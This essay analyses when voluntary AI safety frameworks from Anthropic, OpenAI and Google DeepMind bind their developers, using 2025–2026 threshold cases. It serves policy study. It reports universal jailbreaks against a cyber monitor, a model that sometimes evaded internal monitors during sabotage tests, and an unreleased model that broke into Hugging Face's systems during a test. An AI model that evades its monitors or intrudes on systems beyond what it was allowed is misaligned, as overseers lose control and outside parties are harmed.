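# Should voluntary AI safety commitments bind when their thresholds are unclear or following them seems unwise?

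## What if-then safety commitments are and in what sense they can bind

An if-then commitment is a rule that an AI developer sets for itself in advance: if a model reaches a specified level of dangerous ability, the developer must have specified safeguards in place or delay. Developers publish these rules in documents generally called safety frameworks. One of the first was the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. A developer usually writes its own framework, runs the tests, interprets the results and approves any changes to the text. It is therefore not obvious what the rule obliges the developer to do when the tests are inconclusive or when following the rule looks like a mistake.

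Anthropic ran into the problem of inconclusive tests in November 2026. Its RSP has a capability threshold for AI that speeds up AI research, some form of which dates back to at least March 2025. Under the current wording, the company counts the threshold as met if, among other conditions, it will "observe or expect" AI capabilities improving at double their earlier rate. In the 9 November system card (the safety document that accompanies a release) for a new model, Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic judged that the model had not met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". A day later, in an amended prospectus for its stock market listing, the company told investors that it had "met this threshold based on what we expect from future models". Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, compares the two documents and concludes that both can be true, since the system card is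 about a single model and the prospectus is about where Anthropic expects its research to go.

The measurements don't settle whether Anthropic had crossed the threshold. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, had just finished an eleven-week investigation of Anthropic's research. In a passage reproduced in The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, it estimated that benchmark scores for Anthropic's models had grown since October 2025 at 1.9 times the previous rate, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. The threshold, a factor of two, is well inside that interval. The evaluators wrote that much of the evidence behind METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) had "multiple plausible interpretations". METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*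 (2026) calls it "plausible" that the models Anthropic had in July had already crossed the threshold, although Zinner reports that most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking they had not. The blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes Ajeya Cotra of METR, who read her colleagues' report alongside the RSP and thought that Anthropic had crossed the threshold. Informed people therefore disagreed about whether the rule applied, even though the model was finished, the estimate was close to the threshold and the rule predated both.

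### The parts of a commitment

Holden Karnofsky, who worked with METR on the idea in 2023, set out the general form of if-then commitments in a 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign-policy think tank. He builds it around one example with five parts: a threat, a capability threshold, a test, a safeguard and a delay.

The threat in Karnofsky's example is a model that can stand in for an expert adviser on chemical or biological weapons. Few people have the expertise to make such a weapon, and fewer still also want to. A widely available model with that expertise would provide it to anyone who wanted to make one. Karnofsky puts the capability threshold (he calls it a "tripwire") at the point where a malicious person with the model's help would have a substantial chance of producing and releasing a catastrophically damaging weapon. In his notes he suggests treating more than 10 per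 cent as substantial, and he imagines a person with a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months, but no deep experience in the field.

If a model reaches that point, the developer may offer it only in ways that reliably prevent a determined user from extracting the advice. The developer must also store the model's weights (its numerical parameters) so securely that a terrorist group would be very unlikely to get them, because anyone who holds the weights can remove the model's trained refusals. These requirements have force because a developer that cannot meet them should delay, neither releasing the model nor even keeping it. Karnofsky adds that this probably means pausing further development once warning signs appear.

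The test is the weakest part. The ideal experiment, which nobody can run, would ask novices to make and release a real weapon using basic equipment and the model, then compare them with a control group that had no model. Karnofsky describes several substitutes, each easier to run but less informative than the last. Researchers can give participants similarly difficult laboratory tasks that use a harmless substance. They can have a human expert play the part of a future model over a chat channel, to learn at which steps advice helps most. Or they can ask the model exam questions about biology and chemistry, which was the usual method when he wrote. An exam is much easier than the real task, so a model that fails is probably safe, but one that passes may or may not be dangerous.

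Tests can also err in either direction. A model may hide an ability that better prompting or further training would bring out, or it may seem to have an ability because it memorised similar questions. Karnofsky's remedy in the primer is a buffer, so that safeguards become due when tests suggest that the threshold is near. In *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, Karnofsky (2024) proposed that developers also describe "limit evals", the hardest tests that anyone could in principle run. If a model passes even those, developers have no practical way left to show that it lacks the ability, and he argues that they should then assume there is a strong possibility that the model has it.

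A real commitment is less complete than this model. The first row of the table in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version effective from July 2026, covers AI systems that can "significantly help" people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain and then deploy chemical or biological weapons "with serious potential for catastrophic damages". This description states both the threat and the threshold. As the safeguard, Anthropic commits to maintaining or improving its protections at AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), one level in its graded set of required safeguards. These protections include classifiers at least as robust as the first ones Anthropic built to screen for dangerous exchanges. The classifiers are programs separate from the AI system itself. The protections also include access controls for trusted users exempt from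 the classifiers, rewards for outsiders who find ways round the classifiers, and security measures.

Anthropic writes that it cannot yet give "highly specific advance detail" about which evaluations will decide whether a model has passed a threshold. The row also includes no commitment to delay. Anthropic promised unconditionally to pause in earlier versions, but its promise now depends on what competitors do. The row attaches a fairly concrete safeguard to a threshold whose main terms ("significantly", "basic", "serious") somebody at Anthropic has to interpret.

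The research threshold from the November case uses an exact number, a doubling of the rate of progress, but everything compared with that number is an estimate, including the rate of progress in a world without AI assistance, which no longer exists. Anthropic defines doubling as making as much progress in one year as two years would have brought at the baseline rate. Because progress compounds, if a baseline year multiplies computing power by 3 and the efficiency of algorithms by 3, for a combined 9-fold gain, doubling the rate means a gain of 9 × 9, or 81-fold, in one year. The baseline is the higher of two rates: the one Anthropic would expect without significant AI contributions to research, and the fastest it has observed without them over at least three generations of models. It must also be plausible that automation, rather than more staff or computing power, accounts for a substantial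 part of the doubling, and a continuation of the trend must seem likely to bring even greater acceleration.

### The main frameworks and the Seoul pledge

Anthropic published the first version of its RSP in September 2023. It loosely modelled the policy's AI Safety Levels on the US government's biosafety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous organisms. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company committed to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level. In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote the policy to separate what it plans to do regardless of what others do from what it recommends for the whole industry. It also introduced regular Risk Reports, in which it explains why it thinks the risks of its models are acceptable. The July 2026 text is the ninth version in under three years.

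Under the first version of its Preparedness Framework, from late 2023, OpenAI graded models low, medium, high or critical in four categories of risk, according to Karnofsky's summary for the Carnegie Endowment. It would release only models that scored medium or below once safeguards were in place, and would halt development of those that scored critical.

Google DeepMind followed in 2024 with its Frontier Safety Framework, which lists "Critical Capability Levels". The first edition linked the "if" to the "then" more loosely than the other two frameworks did, because Google DeepMind would decide case by case which safeguards fitted each level. If a model's capabilities outpaced its safeguards, the company would pause release or development "or implement additional protocols", such as more precise early-warning tests.

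The idea became an international pledge at the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, when sixteen companies from North America, Europe, the Middle East and Asia agreed to publish frameworks by the next summit, in France. The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) records that more organisations had joined by February 2025. Each signatory agreed to set thresholds beyond which a risk would be intolerable without safeguards and, in the extreme case, not to "develop or deploy a model or system at all". The signatories also agreed that it should be possible to assess whether a model has crossed a threshold, a standard that most of the early wording did not meet. They could change their approaches as the science changed, provided they explained the changes publicly. About twelve developers have since published a framework.

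### What the rules are for

The if-then form appeals partly because people who disagree about the danger can accept the same rule. Someone who expects models to have weapons expertise next year will expect the rule to require expensive safeguards soon, while someone who expects they never will have it will expect the rule to require little beyond some testing. The people who design frameworks claim three other benefits for them.

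The most immediate effect of an if-then commitment is pressure to build safeguards in time. A developer that has promised strong security by the time a certain model is ready has a reason to hire security staff now. Karnofsky, in his Carnegie Endowment primer, cites Anthropic's statement that its security, red-teaming and other teams had "to greatly ramp up hiring" to be ready for ASL-3 models. This is some evidence that the pressure is real, but it is a company's account of its own conduct, and nobody knows how many people Anthropic would have hired without the commitment. Karnofsky also hopes for a "race to the top", in which developers compete on the quality of their safeguards because they cannot release powerful models without them.

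Frameworks are also meant as a trial of future regulation. Karnofsky describes a sequence that starts with voluntary rules, moves through industry standards and outside audits, and ends with laws based on whatever has proved workable. He thinks voluntary rules are unlikely to keep risks low by themselves, and that in the long run one should not expect them to stop companies from racing towards large commercial opportunities. The claim that frameworks serve as a trial of regulation has the best support of the three so far, since GovAI names laws in California, New York and the European Union that used the frameworks as a foundation.

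The remaining purpose is shared knowledge of risk. A threshold gives researchers something specific to test for, and requiring a developer to explain its decisions publicly gives others something to check. In the 2026 investigation, however, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative for its main conclusions, though METR could state the conclusions themselves freely. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in a post reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they make METR's work harder to check, but argued that publishing what drives the speed-up would show other developers how to go faster. If he is right, then for this threshold, publishing the information outsiders need to judge the risk would also increase it.

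These purposes call for different degrees of firmness. A trial of regulation works better if the developer can correct flawed rules, because the trial is meant to find them. But the pressure to build safeguards disappears if the deadline moves each time a team is about to miss it. Anthropic tries to serve both purposes. It may change the goals in its Frontier Safety Roadmap, its list of planned safety projects, but it will "strive to avoid" changing them "in a less ambitious direction simply because we are unable to achieve them".

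### Four senses of "bind"

The claim that a framework binds a developer can mean at least four things, and much confusion comes from failing to distinguish them.

A rule binds morally if it amounts to a promise that others have relied on. An engineer may have taken a job because of it, or a legislator may have held back a stricter bill. Breaking the promise wrongs these people, even if they never find out. How far a framework is a promise depends on its wording, which can vary within a single framework. Anthropic introduces its governance measures with "We commit", describes its Roadmap goals as "not hard commitments but rather public goals", and calls the entire policy "a living document". Readers have good grounds to rely on the governance measures, but weaker grounds to rely on any particular goal.

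Reputation binds a developer when it would lose the trust of staff, customers or governments by departing from the rule. This works only to the extent that others can see what the developer does. Several provisions of Anthropic's RSP make its conduct more visible. At least 200 employees receive the unredacted Risk Reports, staff can report suspected violations anonymously, and Anthropic promises not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop former employees from raising safety concerns. A vague threshold weakens this kind of binding, because critics cannot easily show that a company has ignored a threshold when people disagree about where it lies.

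Procedure binds a developer by requiring it to take certain steps before it can change a rule. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), propose a change. The board approves it after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which Anthropic set up as a check on its management. The company must then publish the new text, with a record of the differences, no later than the day it takes effect. Interpreting the policy is much easier than changing it. The RSP gives the Responsible Scaling Officer the task of "making judgment calls on policy interpretation and application", and mentions no board vote or publication for those calls.

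A rule is legally binding if a court or regulator can enforce it. Frameworks were not legally binding at first. Some statutes now refer to them, but Anthropic (2026) still described the RSP as a "voluntary framework" when it announced the February rewrite, and it deals with its statutory duties in separate documents.

A developer can meet one of these demands and fail another. If a board weakens a safeguard by a proper vote and publishes the new text on time, it has followed the required procedure, but an engineer who joined because of the old text may still have a moral complaint. The company's reputation does not suffer if no journalist notices the change.

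### Four ways of departing from a rule

A developer can depart from what its rule seemed to require by breach, exception, reinterpretation or revision. To see the difference, suppose a developer named Larch has a rule that if a model can guide a novice through making a nerve agent, Larch will not release it until its filters stop 99 out of 100 expert attacks. Larch has a new model ready for sale. Tests suggest that the model can do this, and its filters stop 95 out of 100 attacks.

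Larch breaches its commitment if it releases the model while the text still forbids it. It uses an exception if the text contains an escape clause whose condition has been met, for instance that a rival has released an equally capable model without filters. Larch reinterprets the commitment if it keeps the text but changes how it reads it. For example, its safety officer might decide that "novice" means someone who has never been in a laboratory, and conclude that the model has not reached the threshold because the people in the tests were chemistry students. Larch revises the commitment if it changes the text before releasing the model. For example, the board might change 99 to 95, publish the new rule and release the model the next day.

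The public gets the same model with the same filters whether the developer revises its commitment, invokes an exception, breaches the rule or reinterprets it. These options differ in who has to agree and how much an outsider can find out. A revision leaves a dated text that anyone can compare with the old one. An exception depends on a claim about a rival, which others may be able to check. Someone can discover a breach by testing whether the filters meet the rule. A reinterpretation can leave no trace unless the developer publishes its reading.

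Real departures from a commitment are often smaller and harder to classify. In October 2024, Anthropic reviewed its first year under its Responsible Scaling Policy and reported that it had finished one round of tests three days after the three-month limit. This was a trivial breach, and Anthropic then extended the limit to six months, arguing that rushed tests are worse. It had also replaced some of the test tasks specified in the policy without amending the policy. An ambiguous passage may have required an amendment, so this could count as either a breach or a reinterpretation. Anthropic judged that none of these shortfalls had posed more than minimal risk. An exception has to be written into the policy. Karnofsky's Carnegie Endowment primer recommends one that would allow a developer to stop adhering to its commitments if someone who does not share them is close to building a more capable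 model.

Whether a commitment applies can depend on how its threshold is read, as the research threshold shows. When Anthropic rewrote the RSP in February 2026, its phrase about doubling the rate of progress could have meant either faster improvement in AI capabilities or more productive researchers. In April, after readers pointed out the ambiguity, Anthropic amended the text to specify improvement in capabilities and called the amendment a minor clarification. METR later estimated that the rate of this improvement had risen by a factor of 1.9. The Indian Express reports that employees with access to Anthropic's most capable internal model put their own productivity gain at about twelve-fold on average. Such self-reports are weak evidence, but a gain that large would leave little doubt that productivity had at least doubled. Anthropic had a good reason to choose the capabilities reading,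 since doubling the inputs to research does not necessarily double its output. Even so, the choice of reading determined whether Anthropic was near the threshold in November 2026 or far past it.

Larch's test results at least pointed one way, whereas Anthropic's estimate spanned the threshold, so the first question is what a developer should do when it cannot tell whether a model has reached a threshold. The second is when and how a developer may change its rule, given that the people who want the change are often the people the rule constrains. The third is whether a developer should obey a clear rule when nobody doubts that the model has reached the threshold, but the developer has come to believe that obeying would do more harm than good.

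## What to do when it is unclear whether a threshold has been crossed

A developer may be unable to tell whether a model has reached a threshold because the threshold is vaguely worded, the tests are noisy or too easy, people disagree about what the tests show about real harm, or the rule combines two conditions in an unclear way. Editing can fix the wording and repeating the tests can reduce the noise, but resolving some disagreements about harm would take an experiment that nobody could ethically run.

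### Where the doubt comes from

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two capability thresholds, High and Critical, in each of three fields: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model has High capability in cybersecurity if it "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations", including by automating whole attacks on "reasonably hardened targets". Testing a model cannot establish which targets count as reasonably hardened, because that depends on what the phrase means. The post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* calls the threshold "pretty vague" and raises the case of a model that makes human attackers far more effective without automating their work. Whether such a model counts depends on whether "including" introduces an example or the full list.

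Noise matters most when a score is near the cut-off. In February 2026 OpenAI released a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, and treated it as High in cybersecurity, unlike the previous version, GPT-5.2-Codex. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) says the older model was not consistent enough. OpenAI measures consistency with CVE-Bench, a set of real flaws in web applications that a model has to find and exploit, where the two models scored 87 and 90 per cent. OpenAI ran 34 tasks three times each. If both models had the same number of attempts, the gap is about three attempts out of 102, which chance could easily produce. The models were further apart on OpenAI's Cyber Range, a set of simulated networks to break into. GPT-5.3-Codex completed 12 of 15 scenarios there and GPT-5.2-Codex completed 8, though GPT-5.3-Codex failed a scenario that an earlier model had solved.

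A test stops being informative once models score near the top of it. Anthropic had this problem with Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. Anthropic's threshold for AI research was then the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at the company. The model's system card reported that Opus 4.6 had saturated most of the automated tests of research ability, so they no longer helped to show that the model fell short of the threshold.

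People can also agree on a test score but disagree about what it implies about real harm. In OpenAI's biology tests for GPT-5.3-Codex, every model beat the median expert's score of 22.1 per cent at troubleshooting virology experiments. On a test of finding errors in published laboratory protocols, every model scored below the median expert's 42 per cent. Neither result shows whether a novice with the model could produce a pathogen. Cybersecurity tests have a similar weakness, because the simulated networks have no defenders to notice and respond to an intruder. Irregular, a security company that tested GPT-5.3-Codex for OpenAI, found that it succeeded in 86 per cent of attempts at simulated network attacks but solved none of the challenges in a separate benchmark of multi-stage operations. People who disagree about whether the model is dangerous can each cite Irregular's results, and repeating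 the tests would not narrow their disagreement.

The remaining source of doubt is whether both conditions in a rule must hold. OpenAI requires safeguards against misalignment at High capability in cybersecurity. Misalignment means behaviour the developer did not intend, such as a model deceiving its overseers. In its framework, OpenAI describes one of the risks at that level as arising "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction. A reader could read this as requiring the safeguards for every model with High cyber capability, or only for those that also have long-range autonomy.

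### Rule-in and rule-out standards

When the evidence is mixed, a developer's conclusion depends on what it thinks it has to prove. Under a rule-in standard, the developer treats a threshold as reached only if the evidence shows that the model has reached it. Under a rule-out standard, it treats the threshold as reached unless the evidence shows otherwise.

METR's estimate of Anthropic's research speed-up is just short of the doubling that the threshold requires, with a confidence interval that extends well below and well above 2. A developer using a rule-in standard would carry on as before because the speed-up may be below 2, while one using a rule-out standard would apply the safeguards because it may be above 2.

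OpenAI's cyber tests could rule out High capability in GPT-5.3-Codex but could not prove it, because the company describes excelling on all three of its main tests as "necessary but not sufficient" for High capability. GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model to pass all three. If OpenAI had required proof of High capability before applying its safeguards, no score on these tests could have triggered them. Instead, it applied the safeguards because it could not rule out High capability, though it wrote that it had no "definitive evidence" of it.

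OpenAI's framework leaves the decision to "holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence" rather than fixing either standard in advance. In November 2025, OpenAI rated GPT-5.1-Codex-Max as very capable in cybersecurity but below High. By the end of that year, it was planning as though each new model could reach High.

A developer using a rule-out standard also has to set a number, even a rough one, for how much doubt is enough to require safeguards. Nobody can exclude a dangerous ability with complete certainty, so a developer that took "cannot rule out" literally would apply every safeguard to every model.

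### The break-even probability

A simple calculation gives a starting point. Let *p* be the probability that the model has crossed the threshold, *C* the cost of the safeguards, and *H* the harm that they would avoid if it has. The safeguards can be expected to avoid *pH* of harm, so they are worth their cost when *pH* > *C*, or

*p* > *C* / *H*.

Suppose the safeguards would take 1 unit of benefit from society and prevent 100 units of harm if the threshold has been crossed. Society should then want them if the chance of a crossing exceeds 1 per cent.

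The firm that pays for the safeguards may have a different break-even probability. Suppose the safeguards cost it 5 units because customers who dislike the restrictions move to a rival. That loss matters much less to society, since those customers still get a model. Suppose also that the firm would bear only 10 of the 100 units of harm, through lawsuits and lost trust, while strangers would bear the other 90. The firm's break-even probability is then 5/10, or 50 per cent. At any probability between 1 and 50 per cent, a firm that considers only its own interests will leave out safeguards that society would want.

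This gap is a reason to promise a rule-out standard in advance. A firm that weighs its own costs and benefits for each new model will wait until a crossing is as likely as not. If it has promised to act unless it can show that the probability of a crossing is below 1 per cent, it will act when society would want it to. A promise to act when it "cannot rule out" a crossing is weaker, because the firm still decides how much doubt counts. OpenAI used those words about High capability without giving a probability, so they could describe a 2 per cent chance or a 40 per cent chance.

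The formula treats a capability as something a model either has or lacks, but a model just below a threshold may be nearly as dangerous as one just above it. It also assumes that the safeguards would prevent all of the harm. If they would prevent only half, *H* falls from 100 to 50 and society's break-even probability doubles to 2 per cent.

Safeguards can also harm society more than they appear to, because they get in the way of legitimate work. For GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI built an automated monitor to detect harmful or high-risk cyber content. On a deliberately difficult set of examples, only 24 per cent of the model responses it flagged were harmful or high-risk. Many of the people such a monitor interrupts are trying to find and fix security flaws.

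A developer can often spend a few more weeks on tests before deciding, and waiting is safer when the developer could undo a mistake. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* argues that when a company runs a model on its own servers, small-scale misuse would probably come to light before large-scale misuse, and the company could then withdraw the model. A company cannot withdraw stolen weights, so it has less to gain from waiting when the danger is theft.

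Finally, the formula takes *p* as given, but the people who estimate *p* usually work for the company that would have to bear *C*.

### How developers have decided under doubt

Both leading developers applied a rule-out standard when models first came close to their weapons thresholds. In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 protections because it could no longer make a good enough case that the risk was low, though it had not established that the model had reached the threshold for chemical and biological weapons. Karnofsky, who joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025 to work on the RSP, reported in February 2026 that the company still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. By then it had spent nine months on the question and supported a large randomised controlled trial.

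OpenAI made the same choice in July 2025 with ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that can browse the web and operate a computer. It treated the agent as High in biology as a precaution, without definitive evidence that it could help a novice cause severe biological harm, and later treated models in the GPT-5 series as High too. In February 2026, GPT-5.3-Codex received OpenAI's first precautionary High rating in cybersecurity. Public statements about such ratings can leave out the uncertainty. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*, reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, described GPT-5.3-Codex as the first model to hit "high", a firmer claim than the one in the system card.

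Anthropic handled its AI research threshold differently for Claude Opus 4.6. Most of the automated tests were saturated, so it relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its own staff. None of them thought the model could become a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months, even with better supporting software, and Anthropic concluded that the model had not reached the threshold. The respondents used the model in their daily work and knew the researcher's job, but they were few, and they were judging their employer's product. However, the classification made little practical difference, because Anthropic also published a report on the risk that Opus 4.6 might sabotage the company's work, which was the main extra step that crossing the threshold would have required.

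Caution about a model's abilities achieves little if the developer is lenient about its safeguards. OpenAI hired testers to attack the monitor it built for GPT-5.3-Codex, and in 1,375 hours they found six universal jailbreaks, methods of getting forbidden answers that worked on every example in the test. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, took about ten hours to find a jailbreak that succeeded on 78 per cent of a set of forbidden cyber requests, given up to 200 tries at each. OpenAI still released the model, arguing that the monitor was only one layer of protection, that finding a jailbreak takes skill and effort, and that it could detect and ban people who used one. OpenAI may be right, but its framework requires safeguards to "sufficiently minimize" the risk, which leaves at least as much to judgment as any capability threshold.

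### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

Five days after OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, Nolan reported an allegation that the company had broken its own rule. The Midas Project, a watchdog group that tracks AI companies' safety policies, claimed that the model's High cyber rating required safeguards against misalignment and that OpenAI did not appear to have put them in place before deployment. The group's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* treats this as part of a pattern in which companies set aside commitments that conflict with a launch. The allegation had legal weight because SB 53, a California law in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and keep to them.

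OpenAI denied any violation. In a note in the system card, it had already described the framework's wording as ambiguous and said it had always meant that the safeguards are due when High cyber capability occurs together with long-range autonomy. A spokesperson told Nolan that GPT-5.3-Codex had not demonstrated such autonomy in proxy tests, and that internal experts had confirmed this, including the Safety Advisory Group, which oversees the framework. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, replied that the documents did not look ambiguous to him. The Midas Project added that if the rule was unclear, OpenAI should have clarified it before the release.

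The layout of the framework favours the critics. The thresholds are in a table with one column for risks and another for required safeguards. The safeguards entry for High cyber capability includes protection against misalignment "for large-scale internal deployment" and does not mention autonomy. The phrase "in conjunction with" is in the risk column, where it introduces the danger that a model could get past OpenAI's monitoring and so undermine its ability to track every other risk.

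OpenAI's reading is still possible. The safeguard is meant to reduce the risk of a model acting against its developer over a long period, and a model that cannot work alone for long poses little such risk. OpenAI may well have had this in mind when it wrote the table. But a reader who wanted to know what OpenAI had promised would look in the column of requirements, and the company conceded that the text could give the impression its critics had formed.

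OpenAI also used different standards of proof for the two conditions. It treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High in cybersecurity because it could not rule that out, but as lacking long-range autonomy because it had no evidence of that ability. It admitted that it had no "robust evaluations" for autonomy, and the evidence it did have was mixed. OpenAI itself reported "improved long-horizon autonomy" in describing the cyber tests, and the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation saw the model make progress on difficult cyber tasks over tens of hours. If OpenAI had applied the rule-out standard to autonomy too, it would probably have had to assume that the model met both conditions. The safeguards would then have been required under either reading of the commitment.

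The stricter reading need not have stopped the launch. OpenAI's framework accepts, as one safeguard against a misaligned model, the argument that the model cannot carry out harmful tasks on its own. OpenAI could have made that argument in a formal report, with evidence, for the Safety Advisory Group to assess. But the report would have been hard to write without a good test of autonomy. OpenAI could not have relied on its internal monitoring instead, because the monitoring checked the model's activity only after the fact, which the company acknowledged would not be adequate for such a report.

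California's Attorney General would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. The question came up again in July 2026, after an unreleased OpenAI model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test. Fortune (2026) reported that some experts again doubted whether OpenAI had properly implemented the same safeguard. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI had not been monitoring the model, and that its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, explained that the company had underestimated what the model could do. The incident shows that the disputed safeguard addressed a real danger and that a developer can be wrong about what its model is unable to do. It does not show that OpenAI broke its rule in February, because a different model was involved.

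### GPT-6 Astra and the Critical threshold

OpenAI has faced the same kind of doubt at a much higher capability level. On 7 August, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical capability in cybersecurity in a forthcoming model, Astra. A model reaches the Critical threshold if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets from a general instruction.

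The framework's requirement at the Critical level is severe. Under safeguards, the April 2025 version requires OpenAI to "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. OpenAI had not yet specified them in that version, and wrote that it expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical. In August 2026, it repeated the April 2025 definition of Critical almost word for word.

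OpenAI paused only the internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security controls. It also isolated its test environments and began to monitor the model's reasoning for risky actions. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), the company would slow development until the right safeguards were in place. On 18 August it also disclosed a temporary pause in some of its training and a plan to revise the framework.

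The doubt about Astra's abilities did not last long. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, concluded that the model had reached the Critical threshold. Astra had scored 100 per cent on a test of turning known flaws into working attacks. Because the model might have seen those flaws in training, OpenAI built a new test from 20 serious flaws in the software that runs web-page code in Chrome, all made public more recently. During that test, Astra found and used two flaws that nobody had known about. Working with human experts, it also built an attack that took control of a computer when the browser opened a web page, and another that gave an ordinary user full control of a well-protected operating system.

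In the same announcement, OpenAI judged its safeguards sufficient for release. Astra had refused 91.5 per cent of requests in a set of attempted cyber jailbreaks, compared with 59 per cent for the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI restricted the most advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers at first, and released the model on 3 September, less than four weeks after its first warning. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) also reported that Astra could sometimes evade one of the safeguards, the company's internal monitors, when testers asked it to carry out sabotage.

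Whether OpenAI followed its own rule depends on when the requirement to halt took effect and what would have ended it. If the requirement took effect once OpenAI could not rule out that the threshold had been crossed, OpenAI should have halted on 7 August, and its partial pause was not enough. OpenAI could answer that the stricter controls it announced that day were the missing standard, so it met the condition for continuing almost at once. Or it could answer that the requirement applied only from the formal designation, by which time it had the safeguards. On that reading, OpenAI would need confirmation that the threshold had been crossed before it halted, even though it took less disruptive measures when it merely could not rule this out. *Path to Astra* does not refer to a revised framework or explain how the company interpreted "halt".

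The case still supports precaution. OpenAI tightened its controls on suspicion, more than three weeks before it had proof, and the suspicion turned out to be correct. Under a strict rule-in standard, which requires proof before controls are tightened, Astra would have stayed in ordinary test environments for those weeks.

### The grey zone

Karnofsky uses the term "grey zone" for the gap between the point where a developer can no longer make a good case that the risk from its models is low and the point where somebody can make a broadly compelling case that the risk is high. When he helped design the first safety frameworks, he pictured a single threshold that a developer would reach early enough to avoid imposing serious risk on others, but late enough for its warnings to have a realistic chance of persuading governments to act. He now thinks this was a mistake and that the gap may be vast.

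The grey zone is especially hard for rule-out standards because they require a developer to act as soon as it enters the zone, when it has the least evidence to show anyone else. Karnofsky expects that a company that paused alone then would seem to be raising a false alarm, and that its later warnings might carry less weight.

How long the grey zone lasts seems to depend on whether a test can reproduce the harm. OpenAI left the grey zone in 25 days with Astra because the company could let the model attack a real browser in a closed environment and see whether it got in. Nobody can run the equivalent test for a biological weapon, and Anthropic was still in the grey zone nine months after it released Claude Opus 4. The research threshold is also hard to judge quickly, because a rate of progress takes months to measure.

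When doubt lasts this long, the people who assess the risk can come under pressure. Karnofsky describes such pressure at Anthropic before it rewrote its policy in February 2026. The company's leaders thought there was a reasonable chance of reaching two higher thresholds within two years, one for chemical and biological weapons and one for AI research. The policy implied that the company would then have to protect its models against state-backed hackers. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to do this in time except by pausing development, possibly for years, or by putting so much effort into security that the effect would be similar. Declaring a threshold crossed could therefore have badly damaged the company, with little public benefit that he could see. He felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that the models lacked the relevant abilities and that the safeguards were on track. He does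 not think that Anthropic made any unreasonable decisions as a result.

Karnofsky's account deserves some weight because he took part in the work and was admitting something awkward about his employer. But he was also arguing for the rewrite he had led, and the pressure was one of his reasons for it. Someone could accept his account and still conclude that the company should not be the judge. Evaluators who lose nothing when a model crosses a threshold would not feel the same pressure, at least if the company did not choose and pay them. Karnofsky's remedy was to make the consequences of a crossing less drastic, so that the company's own staff could report the risk honestly. Either change would help with the estimate of *p*, but only using outside evaluators would leave the original safeguards in place.

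### Where precaution stops working

A precautionary developer applies the safeguards whenever it cannot rule out that a model has crossed the threshold. This has worked fairly well for ASL-3 and for OpenAI's High ratings. It also reduces the pressure on assessors, because a company that already has the safeguards in place loses little by admitting that a model may be dangerous. But in all these cases the company could apply the safeguards and still sell the model.

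Suppose the only adequate safeguard is a long pause that would cost the firm 12 units, while the firm would bear only 10 units of the harm. Its break-even probability, which is the cost of the pause divided by the harm the firm would bear, is 120 per cent. Since no probability can exceed 100 per cent, no evidence would make the pause worthwhile for a firm that considers only its own interests. A rule-out standard would therefore depend entirely on the firm's willingness to keep its word.

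A long pause may also harm society. If pausing does 40 units of harm but prevents 100 when the threshold has been crossed, it breaks even at a 40 per cent probability of that having happened. A rule that required a pause at 1 per cent would therefore apply far too early. A critic of strict precaution can object both that companies will not comply with such a rule and that sometimes they should not.

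Astra only partly answers the first objection. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that the new monitoring added roughly 20 per cent to the computing cost of the work it covered, and refers to "great cost and delays to frontier research". OpenAI's decision to adopt these safeguards anyway is evidence that a developer will accept a substantial loss because of a suspicion. But OpenAI had its own reasons to tighten security just after the Hugging Face break-in. The release was delayed by only weeks, and OpenAI itself decided when the safeguards were good enough, whereas Anthropic expected a pause that might last years, for safeguards it did not know how to build.

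A developer could reduce the problem by matching its response to the strength of the evidence, with minor measures at the first serious doubt and more disruptive ones as a crossing becomes more likely. OpenAI's treatment of Astra resembled this in practice, but OpenAI had written "halt" in its framework. A company that intends to respond in stages should set out beforehand the stages and the evidence that would trigger each one, so that outsiders can tell a staged response from a broken promise.

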